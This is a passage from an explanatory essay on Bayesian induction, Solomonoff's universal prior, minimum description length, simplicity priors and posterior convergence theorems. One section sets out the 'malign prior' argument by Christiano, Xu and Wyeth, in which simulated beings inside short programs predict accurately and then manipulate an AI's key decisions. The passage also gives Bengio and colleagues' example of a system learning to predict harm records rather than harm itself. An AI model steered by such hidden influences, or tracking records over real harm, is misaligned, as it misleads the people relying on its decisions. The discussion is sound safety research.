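- The forecast is back at 2/4, so the third result is a failure.

The results alternate forever, and theory C's forecasts never come to match this simple pattern. The agent could add "failures and successes alternate" to its set of theories. But the larger set produces a new forecasting method, and the same construction yields a sequence that the new method fails to predict.

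By the guarantee above, a mixture over all computable theories would learn every such sequence, so no program can calculate its forecasts. Solomonoff, and later Leonid Levin in formalizing his work, tried to get around this by adding programs that may stop producing output partway. A computer can list all the programs in this larger set, and their mixture also belongs to the set, so the mixture seems to be a universal method of the same kind as its rivals.

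Sterkenburg shows that this workaround fails once the agent has to make forecasts. A forecast is the ratio of two values of M, which can rise or fall as a computer approaches both values from below. A second diagonal argument proves that a computer can't approach the forecasts from below. If it could, a program could print 1s until it confirmed that the forecast for another 1 was above 50%, then print a 0, and repeat. Each wait would end, because the predictor has to learn a sequence that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, and the predictor would go wrong on it infinitely often. Sterkenburg adds that weakening the computability requirement further doesn't help, because versions of both arguments work at every level.

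A real agent has to stop calculating at some point and issue a forecast. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the whole procedure is a computable method, and Putnam's argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this to argue that supporters of the universal prior can't combine two common defences of it. The first is that approximations make the prior usable, and the second is that the choice of programming language doesn't matter in the long run. The second defence depends on the prior's long-run behaviour, which no computable approximation shares.

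### Minimum description length

Statisticians can keep the charge for length and avoid the incomputability by using a smaller set of theories. Under the principle of minimum description length (MDL), they choose the theory that allows the shortest complete description of the data. In its simplest form, a two-part code, this description consists of the theory followed by the data encoded with the theory's help:

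total length = L(T) + log₂(1/P(D | T))

The second term is the theory's log-loss, because an ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p.

Suppose 65 of 100 trials succeed, and each theory is a constant success rate. These rates form an infinite list ordered by denominator: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a code that needs 2 log₂ k + 1 bits to specify the kth item on such a list.

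| Success rate | Place on the list | Bits for the theory | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 101.0 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 4.2 | 93.5 | 97.7 |
| 3/5 | 8 | 7.0 | 94.2 | 101.2 |
| 13/20 | 125 | 14.9 | 93.4 | 108.3 |

The rate of 13/20 fits the data perfectly, but it takes almost 11 bits more to specify than 2/3 and shortens the encoding of the data by only a tenth of a bit. Under MDL, 2/3 is therefore the better choice. If the success rate stayed at 65%, 13/20 would become the better choice after about 12,000 trials.

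Choosing the theory with the shortest two-part code is the same as choosing the one with the highest posterior under a prior of 2^−L(T), because the total code length is the negative logarithm of the prior times the likelihood. A mixture needs no more bits than the best two-part code, since it adds up the contributions of all the theories. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also notes that two-part codes are difficult to apply to neural networks, because the parameters have to be rounded to a chosen precision before they are encoded, and that choice affects the trade-off between model length and fit. The prequential code avoids describing the parameters by encoding each result using a forecast based on the earlier ones. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some two-part codes cannot be beaten by any other two-part code by more than a constant,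 but such codes require a class of models that can carry out any computation.

The description of a theory can be very long. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Although trained only on text, Chinchilla compressed image data to 48% of their original size, compared with 62% for the PNG format. But the test data came to one gigabyte, and the model's parameters would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ordinary compression programs did better when the size of the model was added to the size of the compressed data.

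### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, keeps all the programs but also penalises long running times. A simple version divides the weight of an L-bit program by the number of steps t it needs to print the data, which gives (2^−L)/t. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. A program of 100 bits that needs 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion) gets a weight of 2^−140, while a program of 120 bits that needs only 2¹⁰ steps gets 2^−130 and is favoured by 1,024 to 1.

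Penalizing long running times makes the prior computable. If a computer ignores every program that needs more than a million steps, the total weight it misses is at most one millionth, and raising the limit can make the error as small as desired. The calculation is still far too slow for practical use. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) analyses how well such priors predict and how long they take to compute.

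Because this prior is computable, Putnam's construction produces a sequence that defeats it, but any program that generates the sequence needs a running time that grows exponentially with the number of trials. The log-loss guarantee for this prior limits the mixture's loss to at most L + log₂ t bits on the output of an L-bit program that runs for t steps. The mixture loses at least n bits in n trials on the defeating sequence, so t must be at least 2^(n−L). An agent that expects nature to be reasonably quick to simulate may find it acceptable to fail on such sequences.

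### Networks trained towards Solomonoff prediction

Since 2024, researchers have tried to approximate Solomonoff's predictor by training neural networks on the output of random programs. If a program is drawn at random for each training sequence, the Bayesian mixture over the programs gives the forecasts with the lowest average log-loss. A network that reached this minimum would therefore make the same forecasts as the mixture without running every program.

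Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated such data with a minimal language of seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Their larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat an estimate of the log-loss based on the programs that had generated the data, a benchmark they call "rather loose". In a separate test on a simpler class of sources, for which an exact Bayesian predictor exists, their largest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched that predictor almost perfectly.

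The networks trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on other algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. But transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, even for the simpler sources, where the exact predictor does not fail. Bloem used randomly initialized networks, fed with random data, instead of random programs. A transformer trained on their output predicted six kinds of unfamiliar data better than chance, and predictions improved with model size.

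A prior that covers every program may still give very little weight to the useful ones. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together. One wrote programs, the other learned to predict their output, and the first was rewarded for programs that extended what the second was already learning. When the programs came instead from a fixed prior in Solomonoff's style, predictions of real text, images and audio improved much more slowly. None of 164 million programs drawn from the fixed prior printed Fibonacci numbers or a geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence, while the program-writing network had found all four by round 512 of training. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the advantage would persist in large ones.

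Li and Teng examine how much extra error a network makes when it only approximates the ideal mixture. If the network's KL divergence from the mixture is η, its extra error, averaged over theories according to their priors, is at most of order η. For a single theory with prior w, however, the extra error can be of order η/w. With the universal prior this is η × 2^K(T), so an η of 0.001 bits could mean an extra error of the order of a million for a theory of 30 bits. Li and Teng's proof uses a predictor that errs only after an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns very low probability. These errors hardly affect the average, but they occur every time under a theory that always produces this sequence. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a network will predict well when the true theory has a low prior.

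Genewein and colleagues argue that ordinary language models are already among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff's predictor, because training on varied text, code and mathematics resembles training on the output of many programs. Ozelim and Zenil (2026) tested language models directly in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a tiny computer and calculated exact posteriors, using a prior that for some tasks also penalized running time. Models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But 45 of the 46 model set-ups whose probabilities were available were further from the exact probabilities than a baseline that chose each next symbol at random. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the exact probabilities. The researchers hadn't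 told the models which prior to use, so the gap may partly reflect different priors and not just poor updating.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that in experiments like Grau-Moya's, the assumptions that make learning succeed come from the program generator that supplies the data. The network undergoes ordinary training and contains no explicit mixture over programs. Sterkenburg has a more basic objection to calling any network an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. Every computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and resource limit, so the label doesn't distinguish good predictors from bad ones. Sterkenburg recommends asking instead which assumptions a given network makes and what kinds of data they suit.

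## Whether simpler theories deserve more weight

Under a prior of 2^−L, a theory that is 100 bits longer than its rival starts with odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against it. The log-loss guarantee doesn't justify such a large handicap, because it applies to every Bayesian mixture, including one that favours long theories.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) argues that an agent doesn't need a prior preference for simplicity, because Bayes factors already penalize complicated theories. But that penalty only affects theories that spread their probability over many outcomes. Suppose an experiment succeeds in its first 1,000 trials. One theory predicts that every trial succeeds, and another predicts success up to the 5,000th trial and failure after that. Both theories gave the results so far a probability of 1, so the Bayes factor between them is 1, and what the agent should expect on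 trial 5,001 depends entirely on its priors.

### What an infinite list forces

One argument for favouring short theories needs only the rule that the probabilities of rival theories add up to at most 1. No more than 100 theories can each have a prior of 1% or more, so every theory longer than the longest of these must have a prior below 1%. The same reasoning works for any other threshold, so priors have to shrink towards zero as theories get longer.

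The average prior of theories of a given length has to shrink quickly as the length increases. There are about a million 20-bit strings, so if each were a theory, their average prior could be at most about one in a million. Each added bit doubles the number of strings and halves this limit.

But the argument permits many priors that nobody would call a preference for simplicity. An agent could give a single 10,000-bit theory a prior of 50%, or favour 1,000-bit theories over all shorter ones. The argument also gives length no special role, because the priors would have to shrink towards zero along a randomly ordered list of the theories too.

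### Popper's straight line

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that simpler theories are less probable because they rule out more. For example, the equation for a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², becomes the equation for a straight line, y = a + bx, when c is zero. Data that lie on a line therefore also fit the first equation, so no coherent agent can give the line a higher probability than the family of curves that includes it.

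Harold Jeffreys, who had proposed with Dorothy Wrinch in 1921 that simpler laws should get higher priors, answered that the theories being compared should exclude each other. Here, the agent should compare c = 0 (a line) with c ≠ 0 (a curve), and it can give the first a prior of 60% and the second 40%. The family that includes both then has a probability of 100%, so Popper's inequality still holds, but it doesn't affect the choice between the line and the curve.

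This reply shows that a preference for simplicity is coherent, but not that it is correct. The axioms would also allow 1% for the line and 99% for the curves. If the agent used a smooth distribution over all values of c, the probability that c is exactly zero would be zero, and no evidence could raise it. Jeffreys's approach therefore requires the agent to assign a positive probability to one exact value in advance. The comparison of dark energy theories also does this by giving even odds to the standard theory, which is a single point in the flexible theory's range.

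Whether a relationship plots as a straight line also depends on the choice of variables. The distance a dropped stone falls is a parabola when plotted against time, but a straight line when plotted against time squared.

### Simplicity's record in science

Many scientists would defend simplicity by pointing to its results. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) review those results in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* and find them mixed. There is little evidence that complex models are better than models with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or how disadvantaged families will fare. But very complex models have successfully predicted the shapes of proteins and improved climate forecasts.

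They also distinguish two meanings of simplicity. A theory can be simple because it allows few patterns in the data, or because it has few components, such as causes or mechanisms. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, is simple in the first sense because it makes extremely precise predictions, but complicated in the second because it has many components. Its success therefore doesn't clearly count for or against simplicity.

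In their account, simplifying assumptions help when they are roughly right. If most new drugs don't work, it makes sense to start by assuming that an untested drug has no effect. The same assumption would work poorly for the side effects of aspirin, which is known to act on the body in several ways. Wrong simplifications can also produce false patterns. For example, simple models of brain activity have shown oscillations where the activity was only changing slowly.

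*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to some problems. If engineers have struggled with a problem for decades, a trivial solution that seems to work probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. It may pass a test on similar data and still fail in use. This distrust is based on experience with a class of problems, and it conflicts with a general preference for short theories.

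Any argument from the record has two further problems. Scientists often try simple models first, so those models have had more chances to succeed. The record is also equally consistent with the rule that simple theories succeed until 2030 and fail afterwards. Anyone who rejects that rule as needlessly complicated is already assuming that simpler rules are more likely to be true.

### The built-in bias of neural networks

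Neural networks provide a more controlled test, because researchers can vary how strongly a network favours simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take seven binary inputs and return a 0 or a 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a network could represent any of 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions.

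They first set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. This gave them the network's prior over functions before any training. They measured a function's complexity K by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 answers. The probability of a given function fell roughly as 2^−K, but the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

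This balance is easy to upset. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), every additional 10 bits of complexity would double the total probability at that level, and complex functions would dominate. Mingard and colleagues weakened a network's bias toward simplicity by drawing its parameters from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the huge number of complex ones.

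They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly:

| Learner | Simple target function | Very complex target function |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the strong bias | predicts well | predicts poorly |
| Network with the weaker bias | clearly worse | predicts poorly |
| Random choice among the functions that fit | no better than chance | no better than chance |

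Mingard and colleagues also multiplied the prior by an approximate likelihood, and the result closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks had learned. On two standard image datasets, networks whose initial parameters were more widely spread also did worse. The researchers could not calculate the likelihoods for networks that large, so the explanation is less certain there.

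The experiment is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps on simple problems. It can't show that the preference is right in general, because all three learners would do equally badly if their scores were averaged over every possible target function. The success of neural networks on real data therefore depends on those data as well as on the networks. Mingard and colleagues add that much of the recent progress of large models probably comes from other biases, which arise during training.

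Mingard and colleagues suggest a possible link between neural networks' prior and Solomonoff's, but Sterkenburg doubts that this adds anything. The networks' prior resembles the one implied by a particular family of compression methods. He considers this resemblance a useful starting point for asking which kinds of data suit the networks, but sees no support in it for a universal standard of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which is further evidence that the networks' bias toward simplicity is robust but doesn't show that it is universal.

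### Simpler in which language?

The universal prior measures a theory's length in some programming language, and a theory that is short in one language can be long in another. Its defenders usually respond with the invariance theorem, which limits how much the languages can differ. If U and V are two universal computers, each with its own language, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x

Here c is the length of a translator, a program that lets U run any program written for V. Putting the translator in front of the shortest V-program that prints x gives a U-program that prints x and is c bits longer, which proves the claim. The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x.

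Even a modest constant can greatly change a prior. A translator of c bits can change a theory's weight by a factor of up to 2^c, which is about 10³⁰ if c is 100. The odds between two theories can change even more, because one theory may become longer while the other becomes shorter. With 100-bit translators in both directions, the odds can change by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰.

Someone can also design a language to favour any theory. Suppose a theory takes 10,000 bits to write in an ordinary language. In a new language, the program "0" stands for that theory, and every other program is an ordinary program with a 1 in front. The favoured theory is now one bit long and has a weight of 1/2, while every other theory is at most one bit longer than before. As Sterkenburg points out, the theorem fixes the constant only once both languages are chosen. Someone who chooses the languages after seeing the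 string can make its complexity differ between them by as much as they want.

Evidence can often correct for a bad choice of language, as it can for any other prior that puts a theory at a disadvantage. But existing evidence can't distinguish between two theories that have made identical predictions so far.

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955) compares two theories that fit the same evidence. A stone is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2100, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so the theories "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have both predicted every observation correctly. But they disagree about emeralds first seen in 2100 or later.

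The grue theory seems more complicated because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if first observed before 2100, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2100, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would seem like the more complicated word to them.

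*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that which program is shorter depends on the computer that runs it. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. A "gruesome" universal computer could make the second program shorter. After ten zeros, a prior based on Python would probably favor another zero, while a prior based on the gruesome computer could favor a one. Solomonoff's theory alone gives no reason to prefer the Python-based prior.

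Goodman thought that people are entitled to prefer "green" because they have used the word successfully in many past predictions. On this view, a good language reflects past experience, and so does a simplicity prior based on it. That may be a sensible basis for a prior, but it is a different justification from the idea that simplicity itself makes a theory more likely.

### Does enough data make the language irrelevant?

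Defenders of the universal prior can accept that the choice of language matters early on but argue that it eventually stops mattering. Whatever the data, one universal prior gives them at least 2^−c times the probability that another does, so neither prior rules out anything that the other allows. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) then implies that the two priors' forecasts will converge with probability 1, according to either prior.

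The theorem is of limited help to an agent that has to act before the forecasts converge. It gives no reason to expect green rather than grue after any particular number of emeralds. Sterkenburg adds that, for some individual sequences, the forecasts of two such priors never converge.

The dilemma in the philosopher Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* arises because the computable approximations that a real agent has to use are not guaranteed to converge. By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives a probability of zero to some infinite sequence that a program can generate. Two approximations may give zero to different sequences, and then they may never agree.

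In an extreme case, one prior treats every result as a fair coin toss, and the other gives a probability of 100% to all results being zeros. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 50%, and the second gives it 100%. Neither is a serious approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, but more sophisticated priors can fail in the same way. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives some probability to an event that the other rules out, the first must also give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

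The approximations would converge if the agent accepted only those that miss the same patterns. But the agent would then have ruled out certain computable patterns in advance, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Neth also considers the objection that an agent's real credences could be those of the universal prior, with the approximations only tools for calculating them. He doubts this, because any physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. His dilemma is less of a problem for subjective Bayesians, who already accept that a prior expresses personal assumptions and that reasonable people may keep disagreeing.

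Sterkenburg finds it unclear what Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, contributes to the universal prior's ability to learn any computable pattern. That ability comes from giving every computable theory some positive weight, and the proof doesn't require shorter theories to get more. An agent could list all the computable theories in any order, give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and eventually learn just as reliably.

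A defender can reply that the order of the theories affects how quickly the agent learns. The log-loss guarantee implies that a mixture learns quickly if the true theory is near the top of the list, so an agent with a simplicity prior learns quickly in worlds that a short program describes. This is an advantage if a short program in the chosen language describes our world, but the guarantee doesn't establish whether one does.

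### Could short programs contain hostile agents?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a stranger objection in 2016. He argued that the universal prior might be "malign", because some of its most heavily weighted programs might contain intelligent beings who are trying to manipulate whoever uses it. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a page that collects versions of the argument, lists restatements from 2018, 2020 and 2025, as well as a 2022 post whose title calls the problem "not a big deal". Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a detailed version:

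1. The universal prior charges for a program's length but not for its running time. A short program can therefore simulate an entire universe, provided that its physical laws and starting conditions are simple.
2. Some of these simulated universes run long enough for intelligent beings to evolve and take control of much of their surroundings.
3. Each program also includes a rule for reading its output from somewhere in the simulated universe. The beings can work out which places a short rule is likely to pick, and control what happens there.
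4. They look for other universes in which someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They simulate that person's world and arrange for the output to match the data the person has seen.
5. The program's predictions have then been perfect, so its weight survives. When the important decision comes, the beings change the output to push the decision in the direction they want.

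The program doesn't have to be long. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. He guesses that it might take about 16 bytes in total to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading the output, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000. He assumes an 8 × 8 pattern would be enough to start life, but nobody has demonstrated this.

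Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns hostile need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. The change does not have to be written into the program, because it results from what the simulated beings decide to do. A short program for our own physics would likewise not mention any of the decisions people make.

The hostile program's weight depends on its length relative to that of a program that simulates our universe and reads out the agent's observations. The hostile program gets about 0.1% of their combined weight if it is 10 bits longer, and about 99.9% if it is 10 bits shorter. The argument therefore depends on a difference of a few bits between two programs that nobody can write.

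Xu thinks the hostile program may have an advantage because the honest one needs many bits to specify where in the universe the observations come from. The beings can concentrate on important decisions and on users whose programming language gives the beings' own universe a short description. He guesses that focusing on those users would multiply the beings' weight by a million to a billion, and focusing on important decisions by another thousand, for a total advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

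Cole Wyeth originally rejected Christiano's malign prior argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he writes that he came to think it has no obvious logical flaw. He changed his mind because the universal prior doesn't assume that its user is a computer or a living thing. Under the prior, the observations might even come from the inside of a star. An honest program therefore needs bits to specify where a robot's sensors are, while beings who simulate only decision-makers get much of that information without using extra bits.

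Wyeth nevertheless suspects that the prior isn't malign "in practice", because so many things would have to be true at once. The beings' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time could take too many bits. The beings would also need enormous computing power and a strong desire to influence universes they can never visit. Each important moment that passes without interference should also reduce the weight of the hostile programs, although Wyeth expects this to happen slowly.

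Wei Dai, whose reply Wyeth quotes, thinks the number of reconstructions could outweigh such obstacles. If one civilization ran a trillion reconstructions of our world, and each had about as much weight as the original, the reconstructions would dominate the predictions. This assumes that civilizations like ours fairly often run such simulations. Xu considers whether the influences of different civilizations would cancel out, but replies that a single simple universe might have most of the influence over any given decision.

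Giving less weight to programs that take longer to run, as the speed prior does, would weaken the argument, because simulating the evolution of life could take an enormous number of steps. Xu accepts that this may help, but warns that a universe where life develops very quickly might still dominate. He also discusses choosing the programming language at random, based on precise historical details, so that distant beings can't easily predict which language to target.

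A reviewer writing below Xu's post argues that the problem threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations and treats its theories as predictions of its own observations, not just one that uses Solomonoff's prior. Xu notes that Christiano makes a similar argument about the priors implicit in neural networks. Neither argument includes an experiment in which this has happened.

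In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter proposed using only programs below a fixed length and running time, which still guarantees few mistakes relative to any predictor within those limits. Another objected that the time limit would also exclude an exact simulation of our own universe. The first commenter replied that this doesn't matter for prediction, because most sciences outside particle physics already rely on approximations that take less computation.

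## When the weights converge on the true theory

Evidence can eventually correct an agent's poor prior, and several theorems describe when this happens. The simplest ones assume that the true theory is among those the agent considers and has a prior above zero. Even then, the true theory's posterior does not always go to 1.

### Independent observations

The strongest result covers observations that don't affect each other, such as repeated trials of one experiment. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues prove that if no two theories in a finite or infinite list make the same predictions, the true theory's posterior probability converges to 1 with probability 1. The true theory is therefore the most probable one from some trial onwards. "With probability 1" allows for exceptions, such as a process with an 80% success rate failing on every trial forever,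 but the true theory gives all such exceptions together a probability of zero.

Each trial changes the log-odds of the true theory against a given rival. The expected change is the KL divergence, which is above zero whenever the theories' predictions differ. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), a paper about agents who are unsure which mechanism they face, uses the law of large numbers to show that the average change over many trials approaches this divergence. The log-odds therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of trials, and the rival's odds shrink exponentially.

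In the example of theory A (50% successes) and theory B (80%), the agent starts out favouring A by 2 to 1. The average log-odds reach the following levels after about this many trials:

| Odds in favour of the true theory | Trials if A is true | Trials if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 100 to 1 | 18 | 27 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 28 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 59 | 75 |

If B is true, 27 trials produce odds of at least 100 to 1 only about 54% of the time. A laboratory that wants a roughly 95% chance of reaching those odds needs about 70 trials, more than the table shows.

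An infinite list of theories requires an extra argument. Suppose the list contains every success rate that is a fraction, and the true rate is 1/2. Some rival rates, such as 501/1,000, are close to the truth, and others are closer still, so there is no minimum speed at which all the rivals lose weight. Bengio and colleagues solve this with a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. It implies that if someone draws a theory at random according to the agent's prior and then generates data from it, the posterior converges to the drawn theory with probability 1. If a theory had a prior of 1%, and the posterior had a 10% chance of not converging to it when it was drawn, the procedure would fail at least 0.1% of the time, which the theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to every theory with a prior above zero.

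The convergence result puts no limit on how many observations the agent will need. If the true theory gives a success rate of 51% and its only rival gives 50%, an agent that starts with even odds needs about 23,000 trials on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the true theory.

### A floor under the true theory's weight

An AI system's observations usually depend on what it has seen and done before. Two theories may then disagree about the first observation and agree about everything after it, so later data can't separate them. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 1% and δ is 5%, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05%.

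The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. W goes up when the true theory loses credence. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the probability that the agent's posterior predictive gives to it. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by p(z)/m(z), so

new W = W × m(z)/p(z)

Because the true theory generates the data, z occurs with probability p(z). The average of the new W is therefore

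sum over z of p(z) × W × m(z)/p(z) = W × sum over z of m(z) ≤ W

where the sums cover the observations that the true theory considers possible. The probabilities m(z) add up to at most 1, so W never rises on average. If B is true and has a credence of one third, for instance, W is 3. A success lowers it to 2.25 and a failure raises it to 6, and the average is 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.

The other ingredient is Ville's inequality, by which a positive quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. An investor could buy the share and sell it as soon as its price reached 20 times what they paid. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the investor would make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price doesn't rise on average. For a theory with a prior of 1%, W starts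 at 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.05%.

No general guarantee can put the floor on the true theory's weight much higher. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 1% and gives a 5% chance that the first observation is a 1. Its only rival gives a 100% chance, and both theories treat all later observations as fair coin tosses. If the first observation is a 1, the true theory's weight falls to 0.0505% and stays there.

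An agent that chooses its own actions can also stop learning. If it wrongly believes an action is dangerous, it may never take that action and so never see the evidence against its belief. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as the main obstacle to proving convergence for Bayesian players in games.

### Theories that make the same predictions

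If two theories give every possible observation the same probability, the Bayes factor between them is always 1, so their odds never change. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) describes an agent that watches someone toss a coin. The agent wants to know whether the coin favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Suppose it starts with credences of 50%, 30% and 20% in the three denominations. After a million tosses it will almost certainly know the bias, but its credences in the denominations will not have changed.

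This ignorance doesn't affect forecasts of further tosses, but it matters when a decision depends on something the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learns about harm from records. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so their odds don't change. If the recording fails, the evidence will favour the theory about records, even though the designers wanted the system to predict the harm itself.

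### When there are too many theories to list

Theory C allows every success rate between 0 and 1. These rates are uncountable, meaning no infinite list can contain them all, and under a uniform prior each single rate has probability zero. The results for lists of theories therefore don't apply, because they require the true rate to have a prior above zero. The agent's posterior can at best concentrate in an ever narrower range around the true rate.

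Doob's theorem still applies, but it allows convergence to fail for any set of rates to which the prior gives zero probability. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) repeats a standard criticism that a prior with all its weight on one rate satisfies the theorem, even though the agent will fail to learn any other rate.

David Freedman proved in 1963 that when an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges on the truth if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, no matter how narrow. Theory C's uniform prior meets this condition whatever the true rate is.

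With infinitely many outcomes, the same condition does not guarantee convergence on the truth. Belot reports another of Freedman's results, that for any two theories, some prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of the true one and still leads the agent to become convinced of the other. This can happen because theories near the truth may be almost right about common outcomes but give far too little probability to rare ones. They lose a lot of weight each time a rare outcome occurs, so a theory that is wrong about the common outcomes can end up with more weight than they do.

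In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found examples closer to ordinary statistics. In these examples, an agent estimates a quantity from measurements whose errors follow an unknown distribution. Even with a natural-looking prior over error distributions, its posterior can stay away from the true value no matter how many measurements it makes.

According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), such examples convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems of this kind. But suitable priors exist. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that the weights converge on the truth if data can distinguish it from its rivals and the prior gives some probability to theories within any given KL divergence of it, however small. Spreading the prior widely doesn't guarantee convergence, so someone who builds an AI system with a very rich set of theories has to check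 a condition like Schwartz's.

### Merging of opinions

Suppose B is true, and a second agent starts out favouring A by 1,000 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Each trial multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor, so their odds always differ by a factor of 500, but their forecasts soon converge. When the first agent's odds on B reach a million to 1, the second agent's are 2,000 to 1, and both forecast a success rate of almost exactly 80%. An agent that gave B a prior of zero would never converge on B.

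The general version is Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which defenders of the universal prior appeal to. Suppose one agent gives a probability above zero only to events that a second agent also considers possible. The first agent must then be certain that the second's forecasts will approach its own as both see the same evidence. This applies to forecasts of the whole future, not only of the next observation. The theorem therefore guarantees that priors "wash out" only between agents who agree on what is possible.

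The theorem also applies to an agent and the true theory. An agent that gives the true theory some weight must give some probability to anything that is possible under that theory. With probability 1, its forecasts therefore approach those of the true theory, even when the observations depend on each other and the theory's posterior doesn't go to 1. In the example where the true theory's posterior was stuck at 0.0505%, the agent's forecasts were correct from the second observation onwards, because both theories predicted fair coin tosses. The guarantee covers only what the agent goes on to observe, not the effects of actions it never tries.

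### Belot's charge of orgulity

Philosophers have often used such theorems to defend Bayesian reasoning against the charge that its priors are arbitrary. Belot thinks the theorems reveal a flaw in Bayesian reasoning, which he calls "orgulity", an old word for pride. His criticism covers a result that goes back to Paul Lévy (1937). For any hypothesis about an endless series of observations, a Bayesian agent must be certain that its credence will go to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

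Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s forever, and an agent wants to know whether the sequence is periodic, meaning it repeats one block endlessly. No finite stretch can settle this, because any stretch could be the start of either a periodic or a non-periodic sequence. The agent gives 50% to the theory that the machine tosses a fair coin and spreads the other 50% over all the periodic sequences.

Belot calls such a prior open-minded, meaning that whatever the agent has seen, some continuations would raise its credence in a periodic sequence to at least 50%, and others would lower it below 50%. A machine built to mislead the agent can exploit this by printing 0s until the agent thinks the sequence is probably periodic, then printing an irregular stretch until the agent changes its mind. It then repeats everything it has printed so far until the agent changes its mind again, and continues like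 this for ever.

Belot proves that sequences on which an open-minded agent keeps changing its mind are "typical" in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding a block of any finite length to a growing sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the player who moves second can always force the finished sequence into it. Here, that player only has to add a block on each turn that pushes the agent's credence above 50% and then below it.

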